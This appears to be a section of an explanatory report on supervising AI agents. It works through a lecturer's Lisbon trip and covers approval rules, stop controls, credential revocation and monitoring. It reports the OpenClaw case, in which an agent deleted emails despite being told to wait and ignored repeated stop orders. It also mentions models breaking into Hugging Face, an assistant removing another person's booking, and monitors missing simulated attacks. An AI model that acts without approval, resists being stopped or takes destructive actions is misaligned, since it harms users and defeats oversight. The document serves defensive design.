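Suppose there is a 50% chance that waiting until morning raises the room price by €30. Waiting then costs €15 on average. Suppose also that 2% of the agent's proposed bookings are wrong, that each wrong booking loses €540, and that the lecturer would catch 60% of them. Her check then saves an average of 0.02 × 0.6 × €540, or about €6.50. On these invented figures, letting the agent book without her would be cheaper on average.

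But she doesn't know that the error rate is 2%. And if silence counted as consent, an attacker could make the request while she was asleep. She would do better to authorise a safer alternative in advance, such as reserving a room that requires no payment and can be cancelled for free. A wrong reservation would do her very little harm. If no such room is available, the agent should wait.

Ending the run may still leave a task partly finished. If the agent has already moved a meeting, the timeout should also trigger a message telling the lecturer what the agent has changed and what it hasn't done.

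### The OpenClaw email case

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, found that she couldn't use her phone to stop an agent running on a Mac mini. The agent was OpenClaw, which is open source, runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps.

According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director*, the director, Yue, asked the agent to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but told it "don't action until I tell you to". Landymore quotes the messages that followed in *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*. The agent said it would trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its list of emails to keep. Yue replied "Do not do that", told it to stop, and finally wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent continued until she ran to the Mac mini and ended the processes by hand.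 It had trashed or archived hundreds of emails.

Fortune's *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) also reports that Yue had told the agent to confirm before acting and couldn't stop it from her phone. All these reports rely on her posts and screenshots, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The lasting damage may have been smaller than the headlines suggest, since people can usually restore archived email and often recover recently trashed email.

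Two things went wrong. First, the agent acted without waiting for approval. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records Yue's explanation that the instruction to wait disappeared when the software condensed the conversation. She had tested the agent for weeks on a small "toy" inbox, and her real inbox was much larger. When she later asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction, it said that it did and that it had violated it. This seems to contradict her explanation, but her question had just mentioned the instruction, so the agent's answer is weak evidence of what was in its prompt when it acted.

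Second, her orders to stop had no effect, probably because OpenClaw's software treated them as ordinary conversation. The software recognises certain phrases as commands to end a run. According to release notes published shortly afterwards (OpenClaw, 2026), the new version added "stop openclaw" and the exact phrase "do not do that", and allowed exclamation marks after a command.

The update helps, but a stop command still has to be the whole message, so the software may not recognise a longer one such as "please stop deleting my email". A button that ends the process would be more reliable, since a person in a panic shouldn't have to guess the right words. An email permission that excluded deletion would have protected her even if she hadn't been watching.

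### What does it take to stop an agent?

How much harm an agent does before it stops depends on how fast it works and how long a person takes to notice and respond. If it deletes 200 emails a minute and the user takes three minutes to reach the computer, she loses 600. A stop button on her phone might reduce this to one minute and 200 emails. If the mail system allowed only 20 deletions an hour, she would lose at most 20 in the first hour even if she noticed nothing. Some accidents, such as the single command that deleted PocketOS's database, happen too fast for anyone to press a stop button in time.

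For slower failures, the stop control should work from another device and act on the software that runs the agent, without relying on the model to follow a stop instruction. Supervisors also need to revoke the agent's access. OpenAI treats this as a separate operation from stopping the agent, because a credential may keep working after the run ends, and revoking it doesn't stop work already under way. If a one-hour token is ten minutes old when the lecturer presses "Stop", a helper agent might be able to use it for another 50 minutes.

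The control therefore has to reach helpers and scheduled jobs too. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and blocks the agent's credentials. This choice of scope helps because stopping the university's whole account would interrupt everyone else's work. Salesforce claims the stop order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but an independent test would be better evidence.

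OpenAI changed its procedure after its models broke into Hugging Face. When monitoring raises an alert about dangerous activity, staff must now pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a sensible default because staff must pause the activity if they are still unsure, but an agent that can delete files could do a lot of damage in half an hour. According to Axios, OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, though that judgement was made with hindsight.

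Automatic stopping also depends on the monitor detecting a problem. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring for Claude Opus 4.6 with 40 simulated attacks, running the monitor ten times on each. It caught eight of the attacks in all ten runs and missed 20 in all ten. The attacks were specially designed and newer monitors may do better, but an operator shouldn't rely on automatic stopping alone.

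After a stop, someone has to work out what happened, so the record should show which actions were completed, which the software blocked, which the agent never started and which have an unknown outcome. If the lecturer stops her agent just after it submits a payment, she should check with the bank before anyone tries again, or she may pay twice. OpenAI advises companies to decide beforehand who responds and what must happen before work resumes, and to practise before giving agents broad autonomy.

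### A complete arrangement for the Lisbon trip

The university can now give each of the travel agent's actions the least supervision that seems safe. It keeps the mailbox separate from the web, as described above. The lecturer first confirms the dates, the budget and her conditions, including that the room must be refundable. The hotel session receives only the €540 maximum for the negotiation.

| Treatment | Actions |
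|---|---|
| Runs freely | Reading the conference organisers' emails; comparing hotels on listed sites in a browser without accounts; writing drafts; moving calendar entries that involve only the lecturer |
| Automated reviewer | Opening a hotel site that isn't on the list; sending messages to the hotel's booking agent |
| The lecturer decides | Moving a meeting with other people; sending an email; making any payment; accepting different dates or terms |
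| Never allowed | Deleting or forwarding email; opening password-reset messages or verification codes; using banking sites; changing another person's booking; changing its own permissions |

**Actions that run freely** are frequent and do little harm if they go wrong. The session that reads email can't send anything out, and the one that reads hotel pages can't access private accounts. A planted review could still steer the agent towards a poor hotel, but the lecturer will see the choice before paying. She can easily restore her own calendar entries, and asking her about each one would make her less attentive to the payment.

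An automated reviewer suits this session because a fixed list of sites would exclude many small hotels, and nobody wants to approve each site by hand. The reviewer can check that a new site belongs to a hotel in Lisbon and that messages to the booking agent don't reveal unnecessary information or accept an offer. It will miss some problems, but these should do little harm because the agent has no access to a payment card or mailbox in this session. The software also limits the negotiation to 20 messages.

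**The lecturer decides.** Her colleagues may change their plans as soon as a meeting moves, and nobody can unsend an email. The earlier rule gives a rough check for the payment. If a wrong booking loses €540, an interruption costs €0.50 and she would catch half of all wrong bookings, then asking her is worthwhile when more than about one booking in 540 is wrong. The software shows her the hotel's name and web address, the dates, the total and the refund terms, all taken from the payment page. It waits for her approval before entering the details of a single-use card, which the agent never sees.

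The agent doesn't need any of the **never allowed** actions to arrange the trip, so blocking them does no harm. The ban on changing other people's bookings addresses a real risk. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that removed another customer from a gym's waiting list while booking classes for its user, and couldn't reverse the change. The university can enforce most of these bans through the agent's permissions. It can't control the hotel's booking system, so there it has to rely on an instruction to the agent and on the reviewer.

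If the lecturer doesn't answer a payment request within an hour, the request goes to the travel office during working hours. At night, the agent may only reserve a room that requires no payment and allows free cancellation. The lecturer can stop everything from her phone. Doing so ends both sessions, stops any helpers, cancels the card, revokes the agent's access and sends her a list of what the agent has finished and what remains uncertain.

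With this arrangement she would probably answer about four questions, one each about the plan, a shared meeting, an email and the payment. Nobody has tested this combination, and it wouldn't be worth building for one trip. If setting it up took the university 40 hours of staff time at €60 an hour, it would cost €2,400, or €4.80 per trip over 500 trips.
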